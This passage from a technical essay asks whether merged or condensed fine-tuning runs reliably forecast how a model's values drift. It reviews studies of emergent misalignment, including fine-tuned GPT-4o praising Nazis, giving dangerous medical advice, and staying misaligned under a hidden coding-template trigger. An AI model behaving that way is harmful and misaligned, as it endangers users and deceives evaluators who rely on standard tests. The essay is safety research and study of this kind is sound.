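$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\sum_y \big(a(y)-b(y)\big)\,p(y) \;-\; S\sum_y a(y)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_y b(y)^2\Big]$$

The first sum is the driving force, which comes from the training data. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers. It pushes $S$ down when most answers are aligned and up when few are.

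The rebound force is stronger when the answers are less varied. The sum of squares is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it refuses in ten wordings equally often. For a model that refuses 90 percent of the time and whose other answers are spread evenly over ten forms, the rebound force is −0.89 with one refusal wording and −0.08 with ten. The theory therefore predicts that if a model is trained on a single stock refusal, later training can easily undo its refusals.

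Huang and colleagues trained base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained first on misaligned answers returned to their starting level just as readily after training on good ones. The researchers also compared four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to ten different styles. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

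The same theory predicts what the researchers call rehearsal priming, in which a model relearns a behaviour faster than it first learned it, even after its measured behaviour has returned to where it began. For example, suppose two models each refuse half the time, so they score the same on a test of refusals. Each has two ways to refuse, A and B, and two ways to comply. The first model gives all four answers equally often. The second has trained on A before, so it gives A 40 percent of the time and B 10 percent. One step of training on A raises the refusal rate of both models, but the increase is 42 percent larger for the second because its refusals already match the training data better.

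To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour for up to 1,024 steps, reversed it, and then trained on the original data again. They began the last stage from checkpoints that scored within half a percentage point of the starting model for safety and within three points for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster. This held for safe answers, misaligned answers, and positive and negative film reviews.

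They also found a direct trace of the earlier training. Gemma-2-2B at first gave the tokens of the safe answers an average log-probability of −1.376. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, the model's measured safety was back at its starting level, but the average log-probability was −1.041, so each token was typically about 1.4 times as likely as before. After 128 steps and a reversal, the average was −1.152.

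These experiments support the theory indirectly, since Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces in models of this size. The theory also covers only SFT on limited data. The safe answers came from another model, Qwen3-8B, and the unsafe ones from an existing dataset, so some of the trace may be familiarity with a writing style.

The main risk in condensing comes from a habit that appears and then disappears within the stream. Suppose one update teaches a coding model to avoid risky edits and a later one corrects this. Merging the two updates would largely cancel their opposing gradients, so the condensed model would never have had the habit. It could match the reference model on every test and still pick up the habit more slowly than the reference model would if the reward went wrong again. Updates that introduce a fault should therefore stay separate from updates that correct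 it.

### Bad behaviour that remains under a trigger

Earlier training can also still affect a model's answers to unusual prompts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on unrelated questions, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

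Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to remove the resulting misalignment by training the model on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. They tested it with eight questions unrelated to code. After all 10,000 conversations, the share of misaligned answers was near zero. But when they added a system prompt with instructions to answer inside a Python template, the share rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent.

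The remaining rate of 0.41 percent is small, about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three seeds). In the checkpoint the researchers examined in detail, such answers came from only two of the questions. Still, the original GPT-4o gave none, and the pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 and when other benign data replaced the conversations.

The effect was much larger when the two kinds of data were in one dataset. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time after training on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code, and 25.0 percent of the time after training on one with 90 percent. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent for every mixture with up to 90 percent insecure code.

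Dubiński and colleagues did not aim to compare pooling with sequential training, and the amounts of data may differ between their experiments. But their results suggest that if an early update contains bad examples and later ones are benign, condensing the updates into one pooled run could leave far more triggered misalignment than the original sequence did, while standard tests would show almost no difference. Comparing the pooled and sequential runs therefore requires prompts that resemble the feedback from each part of the stream.

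### Sudden transitions during fine-tuning

In some published training runs, emergent misalignment rises abruptly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps. At each saved checkpoint, they compared the model with a copy trained on secure code, scoring both models' answers from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. In one run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply and reached 3.06 points by the end. By step 8, the model had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding task.

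In other runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came later, anywhere from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. Part of this delay may be statistical, since a gap that grows slowly is at first too small to detect. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more with just one, so the retraining floor can be high for this behaviour.

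Merging updates makes a transition harder to locate. If a laboratory condenses 40 steps into two, its checkpoints correspond to steps 20 and 40, both after the change in the DeepSeek run. It would see a misaligned model but miss the earlier stage when the model could do the task without being broadly misaligned.

A merged step can also end on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a model's share of bad answers depends on one weight and rises steeply around $\theta = 1$:

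$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-1)/0.02}}$$

If the reference run ends at 0.98, the share is 27 percent. A merged run that moves 4.5 percent too far, as in the earlier calculation for ten merged steps, ends at 1.024, where the share is 77 percent. A merged run can instead fall short when the pull on a weight grows during training, as it does for a rare answer that earns a reward. If the reference run ends at 1.02, the share is 73 percent, and a merged run that falls 4.5 percent short has a share of 22 percent. The same errors hardly matter far from the threshold. If the reference run ends at 0.5, the share is effectively zero with or without them.

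Matching performance on the task does not prevent such errors. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 percent of the default learning rate, and it kept 97.7 percent of its task performance with 76.5 percent less misalignment. This run moved the weights much less in total, whereas a condensed run tries to move them the same distance. Still, the result shows how much broad behaviour can vary between models that are almost equally good at their training task.

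The abrupt pattern is not universal. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early and grew as the models learned the task, so no checkpoint had learned at least 90 percent of the task without also becoming misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked in the weights of Qwen2.5-14B for a sudden change that an earlier study had reported. They found one local turn around step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment and did not recur in later phases of training.

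Rao and colleagues also found a false case of path dependence. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not restore it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the risky advice misaligned the model again. A laboratory that finds a lasting effect of an earlier update should check for such superficial differences before attributing the effect to the model's values.

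In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for condensing. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that raised the rate repeatedly. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as training loss fell. They found no schedule that gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. In this setting, then, the training path had little effect on alignment once the models had learned the data equally well.

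This can be true even if misalignment appears after a model has learned the task, because the training loss can keep falling after the task score levels off. This is a reason to compare condensed and reference runs at equal training loss as well as at equal numbers of examples. If the behaviour changes abruptly between two checkpoints of a condensed run on logs, the laboratory can repeat just that stretch of training in the original small steps.

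### Linear mode connectivity

Behaviour on a fixed set of prompts can miss hidden differences, so it helps to have a test that looks at the weights. Linear mode connectivity tests whether two models lie in the same low region of the loss surface. The laboratory mixes their weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{cond}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

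and measures the loss of each mixture. By the criterion in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), the two models are connected if there is no significant rise in loss or drop in performance along the way. A rise between two good models is called a loss barrier. The test needs no further training, only a few evaluations of mixed models.

We can apply the test to the one-number adapters from the beginning, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(BA-1)^2$. The adapters $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both have zero loss. Halfway between them, both numbers are zero and the loss is 0.5, so a barrier separates them. The adapters $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ also have zero loss, and the loss never exceeds 0.008 on the straight line between them. There is practically no barrier, yet these two adapters responded very differently to one further gradient step. A barrier is evidence that two runs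 ended in different regions, but its absence does not guarantee the same response to further training.

Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are often connected. *DiLoCo* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model on different tasks or with different settings, then averaged their weights without meeting a barrier. A condensed run and its reference run also share a starting point and most of their data, so they are probably connected.

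*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined models fine-tuned on three text-classification tasks. Models that did equally well on ordinary test data sometimes used different strategies. Some ignored word order, which showed only on specially designed examples. Models with the same strategy tended to be connected, meaning that the loss on ordinary data stayed low along the straight line between their weights. Between models with different strategies, the loss tended to rise. Some runs became increasingly disconnected from the others as training continued.

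A laboratory wants to catch this kind of difference, because the barrier appeared on ordinary data even though the models behaved differently only on unusual data. However, the evidence comes from classifiers, and refusals may not produce such clear barriers, so it would help to measure each mixture's refusal rate as well as its loss.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network may still retain what it learned before. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used standard methods to train networks on changing tasks, in experiments with ImageNet images and with reinforcement learning. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

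Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

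Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh, and the larger models at first got better. The effect was small at these scales, often just a few percent or less. The researchers fitted a formula to its onset:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts an onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. A 2025 study by Springer and colleagues fits these predictions: models with 1 billion parameters fine-tuned less well after pretraining on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed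 no consistent loss at that point.

Models can lose plasticity even without sudden changes of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three small models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and these declined too, although the 27-million-parameter model did so later than when it learned the languages one at a time. Pretraining may therefore have reduced a deployed model's plasticity before its first update. *FIRE* (2026) similarly found that the longer language models had already trained, the less well they adapted to new data.

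Short fine-tuning seems to do much less damage. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, code and general questions in turn, with 20 passes through each dataset. The later tasks became only slightly harder to learn.

For a large deployed model, 90 days of updates may be too few for the effect to matter. The formula predicts that the effect begins at about 80 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters, but that model is more than 300 times as large as any the researchers measured. The formula is also based on pretraining, and the effect could develop faster or more slowly when a model is fine-tuned on rewards or preferences.

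It's also unclear whether a condensed run would reproduce the loss of adaptability. A condensed run that merges updates can process as many tokens as its reference run in far fewer steps. If the loss depends on the number of steps, the condensed model will stay more adaptable than the deployed one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units and changes in attention, but none of these consistently tracked the loss of adaptability, so its cause is still unknown.

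The difference would matter most late in a stream. If the deployed model has become harder to change, new feedback will shift its values less than the condensed run predicts, and safety training meant to correct a fault will also be less effective. A laboratory can check for this by training copies of both models on the same new task and comparing how quickly they learn.

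## How to test whether a condensed run can stand in for the full one

No published study appears to have trained a model on a full stream of small updates, trained it again on condensed versions of that stream, and compared the resulting values. The nearest comparisons come from work with other aims. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on code both in one update and in three, but did not set out to compare the two. Tamine and colleagues compared pooled preference training with sequential training, but only on ordinary answers. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers random variation and task order in agents that learn through a text memory. A lab that wants to rely on condensing therefore has to make the comparison itself, on a stream short enough to run in full.

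### A reference run of 64 updates

A stream of 64 updates is convenient because 2, 4, 8 and 16 all divide it. If each update is one gradient step on 100 pieces of feedback, a full run uses 6,400 pieces. Even at *k* = 16, a condensed run has four updates, so the laboratory can compare every run with the reference run at the same four points. Some of the runs need fresh feedback, so another language model can simulate the users.

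The laboratory should first repeat the reference run with several random seeds and check that it changes the model's values. Suppose the laboratory will accept a difference of up to 3 percentage points in refusal rate between the condensed and reference runs, but the reference run lowers the rate by only 2. The starting model would then pass as a substitute for the trained one without any fine-tuning. The stream needs so much feedback against refusing that the rate falls by perhaps 10 points or more.

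Each arm of the experiment changes one thing, and a last arm combines the changes that a real forecast would make:

| Arm | What happens to each group of *k* updates | Source of feedback | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | nothing | newest model | 64 |
| Merged | one large step on all the feedback | log of the reference run | 64/*k* |
| Released less often | small steps, with one release at the end | latest release | 64 |
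| Shuffled | small steps on the feedback in random order | log of the reference run | 64 |
| Sorted | small steps on the feedback grouped by topic | log of the reference run | 64 |
| Combined | one large step, then a release | latest release | 64/*k* |

If the merged arm fails at *k* = 8 and the shuffled arm passes, the long steps are probably the cause, since both arms pool the same feedback. If only the sorted arm fails, the laboratory should stop grouping by topic. The arm with fewer releases shows the effect of stale data. If each of these arms passes but the combined arm fails, small errors are adding up or making each other worse.

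With five seeds for each *k* in each of the five condensed arms, the experiment takes 100 runs plus the reference runs. Every run processes 6,400 pieces of feedback, so those 100 runs take roughly as much compute as 100 reference runs. This is practical only with a small model or a short stream.

Logged and live feedback need separate estimates of the retraining floor. Repeated runs on a log differ only in the randomness of training, but in live runs the simulated users also say different things each time. The laboratory should therefore repeat the reference run both on its own log and with fresh users.

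If the developer tests each model before release and rejects some, the live arms should do the same. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed in November 2025 that an aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if developers select each one for apparent alignment on fixed but unreliable measures. They did little testing of this. If they are right, the number of modifications itself affects drift, so a live run at *k* = 16, which goes through four rounds of selection, could drift less than the reference run, which goes through 64.

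A reference stream about a single topic could also mislead the laboratory. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The models' internal activity on the first few words of unrelated text revealed the subject. The paper warns that such models may be poor substitutes for models with broader training, and found that mixing in unrelated data removed most of the trace.

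### What to hold fixed

Ideally, a condensed run would match the reference run in training examples, total learning rate (the rate multiplied by the number of steps), and final distance from the starting model, but it generally can't match all three at once.

In the one-weight example with $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, 64 small steps cover 47.4 percent of the distance to the minimum. Four merged steps at 16 times the rate use the same examples and have the same total learning rate, but cover 50.2 percent. Lowering the merged rate by about 7 percent makes the distances match, but it also lowers the total learning rate. In a much flatter direction, where the original merged rate was almost exact, the merged run then covers about 7 percent less distance than the small steps. Adding or dropping steps instead would change how much data the model sees.

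Both runs should use the same examples, because different data could itself change the result. The laboratory can train the condensed run twice, once with the same total learning rate as the reference run and once to the same distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts. If the values match those of the reference run only in the second version, the first learning rate was wrong, and a better rule for setting it might fix the problem. If they match in neither, the path the weights take during training probably matters.

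Researchers should choose the learning rates on one stream and judge the results on another. Otherwise they could try learning rates until one happened to reproduce the full run's refusal rate, and learn little about whether it would work on the next stream.

Distance in weight space is a less reliable criterion. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows how a plausible measure of weight changes can fail. Rank counts the independent directions in a change to a weight matrix. When every direction stronger than 1 percent of the strongest was counted, a supervised fine-tuning update had 97 percent of the maximum rank, while the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, had 99.6 percent. Stable rank, which gives more weight to the strong directions, was 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. For condensing, the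 natural baseline is the same measure applied to two reference runs with different seeds.

### The AlphaWiSE control for the number of updates

Condensing by merging always changes the number of optimizer steps, which can be mistaken for an effect of the data. For example, in *AlphaWiSE*, Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined two fine-tuned versions of a model that links sounds, images and text. Their method learns 499 mixing coefficients, one for each block of weights, from a small set of stored examples.

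One experiment varied the number of stored examples but used 150 passes through the data for every fit, so fits on fewer examples also had fewer updates. A follow-up repeated the smaller fits with as many updates as the fit on 840 examples. The score is how often the model ranked a correct text first for a sound.

| Stored examples | Updates in 150 passes | Score | Score with 18,450 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
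| 84 | 1,200 | 0.2437 | 0.3026 |
| 210 | 4,050 | 0.2661 | 0.3026 |
| 420 | 8,850 | 0.2900 | 0.3043 |
| 840 | 18,450 | 0.3038 | 0.3038 |

The small fit, on 84 examples, did worse mostly because it had too few updates. Matching the number of updates closed 98 percent of the gap, although the third column alone would suggest that 84 examples are far too few. Each coefficient started at 0.5, and Adam limits how far one update can move it. In most phases of the experiment, the small fit had only 150 updates, so every coefficient stayed within 0.04 of its starting value. In the last phase of the fit on 840 examples, the coefficients ranged from 0.19 to 0.79.

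The choice of test mattered too. When the model had to find text for an image rather than for a sound, its score hardly changed with the size of the memory, so a laboratory that used only that test would have missed the undertrained fit.

The control has limits. To match the larger fit's number of updates, the fit on 84 examples made roughly 15 times as many passes through its data. Its coefficients correlated at only 0.81 with those of the larger fit, even though the two scored nearly the same. The experiment also measured retrieval, so it provides no direct evidence about values.

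A condensed run uses the same data in fewer updates. At *k* = 16, Adam takes four steps instead of 64. If the laboratory raises the learning rate too little, the weights barely move and the model keeps its original refusals, which could be mistaken for evidence that pooling feedback protects them.

The shuffled arm guards against this mistake because it pools the feedback the same way but keeps all 64 steps at the original rate. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's control with 1,032 steps instead of 936 served a similar purpose for a much smaller change.

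### Measuring values and catching a damaged model

The main measures should cover the behaviour the laboratory wants to forecast, such as the share of harmful requests the model carries out, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and its positions on contested questions. The laboratory should also record which prompts the two models treat differently.

A training run can also damage a model. Westover's notes *Alignment drift* (undated) give practical advice on distinguishing damage from a change in values. Westover proposes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on generic data and measuring misalignment throughout. A rise in measured misalignment could be misleading if the model is "fried", meaning that its abilities have severely degraded.

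Westover suggests MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a first check. A good score is necessary but not sufficient. A better check is to ask the model which answer common-sense morality recommends, or which answer its developers would want. If the model can still identify the right answer but chooses the wrong one more often, its values have probably changed.

A laboratory that looks only at harmful choices can mistake two different models for equivalent ones. Suppose two models each choose the harmful option in 30 percent of two-option questions, but when asked directly which option is right, one answers correctly 98 percent of the time and the other only 70 percent. The first has probably changed what it favours, while the second may just be failing to understand the questions.

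Westover's proposed format always puts the harmful option first. A damaged model that tends to pick the first option would look misaligned, so the laboratory should swap the order in half the questions. Westover recommends reading the model's reasoning to check that a question about self-preservation, for example, does not measure obedience instead.

Faulty questions can affect the result as much as faulty models. According to Westover, if someone checks *X* questions and finds no problem, the share of bad questions is probably at most 1/*X*. That is somewhat optimistic, because if one question in 100 is bad, a check of 100 questions still has a 37 percent chance of finding none. The usual 95 percent upper limit is about 3/*X*, or 3 percent after 100 clean checks, which is as large as the 3-point margin in the example. It therefore helps to follow Westover's other suggestion and, once an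 effect appears, check the questions that produced it. For condensing, these are the questions on which the two models disagree.

Westover recommends a learning rate of about 0.00002, usually without decay, and data that teach neither good nor bad behaviour. These choices suit an experiment on whether ordinary training causes drift, but a test of condensing has to use the developer's own schedule. The test's feedback should also put pressure on the model's values, because otherwise there may be no change to reproduce.

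The tests should also repeat the questions with prompts that resemble each part of the feedback, as the insecure-code experiments did with a coding template.

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internal activity, so the laboratory could also measure the difference in activity between the reference and condensed models, averaged over the first few words of many unrelated texts. If this difference corresponds to a topic from the feedback, one run has probably absorbed that topic more strongly than the other. The difference between two reference runs again provides the baseline. Nobody seems to have used the method in this way, and a difference in activity may not change behaviour.

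### A common further-training step

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee how it will behave afterwards. The laboratory should therefore give the final models from the condensed and full runs the same additional training and test them again.

To compare how the condensed and full-run models respond to further training, a laboratory should train both on the same examples in the same order, with the same learning rate and the same starting optimizer state. One copy of each model should receive an update of ordinary feedback, and another copy should receive an update of safety training. The first update shows how easily each model loses its refusals, and the second shows how easily a developer could restore them. If the laboratory plans to continue the stream from the condensed model, the next few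 real updates are the most relevant further training.

### Showing that two runs are equivalent

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. A few noisy runs rarely rule it out, even if condensing has a large effect, so a nonsignificant test is poor evidence that two training methods give the same result.

An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every difference that would matter. The laboratory first chooses a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, and then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two methods. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the test shows equivalence with at most a 5 percent chance of a false pass. For *n* seeds per method, the interval is

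$$d \pm t\, s\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two averages, $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds, and $t$ comes from a standard statistical table (1.86 for 5 seeds per method and 1.73 for 10).

Suppose the condensed runs refuse 1 point less often than the reference runs on average, the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, and the margin is 3 points. Taking $d$ as the size of the fall gives these results:

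| Seeds per method | 90% interval | Difference detected? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.35 to 3.35 | no | no |
| 10 | −0.55 to 2.55 | no | yes |
| 40 | 0.26 to 1.74 | yes | yes |

With five seeds, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than 3 points. Ten seeds rule out the larger falls. With 40, the laboratory can tell that condensing has an effect and that the effect is too small to matter for its purpose.

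With five seeds, the test would show equivalence only about 40 percent of the time even if the true difference between condensed and full runs were zero. With ten seeds, it would do so nearly 90 percent of the time. Adding test prompts can't make up for too few seeds, because it makes the measurement of each model more precise but doesn't show how much results vary from one run to another.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. In the arms that use logs, the laboratory can give each condensed run the same log and random seed as one reference run and analyse the difference within each pair. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.75, five pairs give an interval of −0.35 to 2.35 in the same example, which is enough to show equivalence. Live runs usually benefit less because their feedback soon diverges.

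The developer should set the margin before seeing the results and base it on the decision the results will inform. If a 3-point fall in refusals would lead the developer to stop a release, the margin has to be smaller than 3 points. It still can't be smaller than the retraining floor.

Requiring a condensed run to pass on every measure keeps the risk of a false pass at 5 percent, but makes false failures common. If a perfect method has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it passes all ten only about a third of the time. A few main measures, chosen in advance, are therefore better than a long list.

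### Extrapolating to *k* = 1

When a stream is too long for the laboratory to do the reference run, the laboratory may still be able to estimate that run's result from several condensed runs. Numerical analysts do something similar in Richardson extrapolation, where they solve a problem with two step sizes and use the difference between the results to estimate the answer for a smaller step.

The merging error in the earlier calculation was proportional to $k - 1$, so the measured rate changes linearly with *k*. Suppose a model carries out 10 percent of harmful requests at *k* = 4 and 14 percent at *k* = 8. The rate rises by 1 point per unit of *k*, so the predicted rate is 8 percent at *k* = 2 and 7 percent at *k* = 1, the full stream.

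A run at *k* = 2 checks the prediction. If a harmful habit appears only when steps exceed some length, the rate at *k* = 2 might be 3 percent instead of the predicted 8. The straight line would then be wrong, and its prediction of 7 percent for the full stream could not be used.

Extrapolation also magnifies noise. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and five seeds at each *k*, the average at *k* = 4 has a standard error of 0.9 points, while the prediction for *k* = 1 has a standard error of 1.7. The check at *k* = 2 is noisy too, and would reliably detect only an error of several points.

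A straight line that fits at small *k* may not fit at larger values. The table compares the line with a model whose rate follows the steep curve from the earlier threshold example. The model's weight is 0.95 at *k* = 1 and rises by 0.002 each time *k* increases by 1.

| *k* | Straight line | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 8% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 14% | 14.2% |
| 16 | 22% | 26.9% |
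| 32 | 38% | 64.6% |

Up to *k* = 8, the condensed and full runs were indistinguishable in practice. The first sign of a difference appeared at *k* = 16, which is a good reason to include that run even if the laboratory never intends to condense that far.

Staleness can also make a straight-line extrapolation inaccurate. In the example of the rare rewarded answer, the answer's final share was 14 percent with a release every 10 steps and 7.5 percent with one every 100. A line through these results predicts about 14.7 percent for a release after every step, but the actual share was 16 percent. The laboratory should therefore extrapolate each arm separately, since errors from merging and from stale data may follow different curves.

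### Proposals for evaluating trajectories

Several recent proposals could supply parts of this experiment. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a learning system's behaviour develops over time instead of testing only the version at release. They write that testing after every change would be ideal but is infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user.

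One proposal is to build sandboxes in which a system learns from long sequences of controlled interactions. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and test the system's abilities and tendencies. They could use the results to train a monitor, a separate model that predicts how the system's behaviour will change after further interactions.

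A sandbox of this kind could host the reference run and the live arms. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose replacing many updates with fewer, or report testing it. They focus on systems that learn continuously on their own, and exclude new versions that a developer releases. Cursor's five-hour cycle falls near the boundary between the two.

Other work supports testing repeatedly during a run. The 2022 paper *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* warned that sparse evaluation can miss harmful changes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that a short protocol gives stronger evidence than a long run with a single final score. The protocol tests one ability before the system learns it, just afterwards and again after a controlled update. The paper recommends comparing matched runs with and without the learned state, and recording what changed between tests.

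*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) introduces EvoPathBench, a benchmark that applies this idea to agents in a trading environment. One kind of task sequence tests whether learning builds up, another whether later tasks damage it, and a third whether an agent adapts when a rule is reversed. The third would be especially useful for condensing, since merging updates can make a lesson and its correction cancel out. EvoPathBench tracks changes to an agent's stored materials rather than its weights, so a laboratory would have to adapt the sequences for weight updates.

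### From 64 updates to 432

A condensed run that passes on 64 updates could still fail on 432, because errors may accumulate. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) offers a useful way to measure accumulation, although it studies splitting the same training text into different tokens rather than condensing updates. Starting from the same checkpoint, the paper calculates how the different split changes the update on each of several batches, then tests whether these changes point in a common direction.

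Its statistic ρ is the average inner product between the changes on two different batches, divided by their average squared length. It is 0 if the changes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If *n* such errors simply add up, the typical length of the total, relative to a single error, is

$$\sqrt{n\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)}$$

For 20 condensed updates, this is 4.5 if ρ is 0, 7.6 if it is 0.1, and 20 if it is 1, so even a weak common direction matters in a long stream. A laboratory could use several blocks of feedback to compute the same statistic for the difference between one merged update and the small updates it replaces.

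In the paper's experiments on addition problems with a 500-million-parameter model, ρ at the highest level of re-encoding with low-rank adapters fell from 0.145 after 8 ordinary updates to 0.096 after 32 and 0.092 after 64. A laboratory should measure ρ at several checkpoints because an early value could be misleading.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two further obstacles to forecasting. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the refusal rates of two runs initially differ by 0.01 points and the gap doubles every ten updates. After 64 updates the gap is only 0.8 points, well inside a margin of 3 points, but after 100 updates it is about 10. Chaos would show up in the repeated reference runs, whose results would spread apart faster and faster over the four checkpoints. A condensed run could not then predict how one particular deployed model would turn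 out, though it might still predict the range of likely outcomes.

The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are stable patterns of behaviour that different runs converge towards. The model might end up refusing requests with some seeds and complying with others. The averages of the condensed and reference runs could then match even if few individual runs were close to the average, so the laboratory should compare the full spread of results.

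Rare outcomes are hard to rule out with a small sample of runs. If none of ten condensed runs settles into a harmful pattern, the true share of runs that would do so could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out more generally that one run is enough to show that another attractor exists, but no set of sampled runs can prove that there are no more.

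A laboratory can reduce the remaining risk by running parts of the real stream in full. For example, it could run 16 small updates from an early checkpoint of the condensed run and 16 from a late one, then compare each stretch with a single merged update on the same feedback. This requires 32 small updates instead of 432. It would show whether the method becomes less accurate as the model changes, but it could not detect errors that take more than 16 updates to build up.
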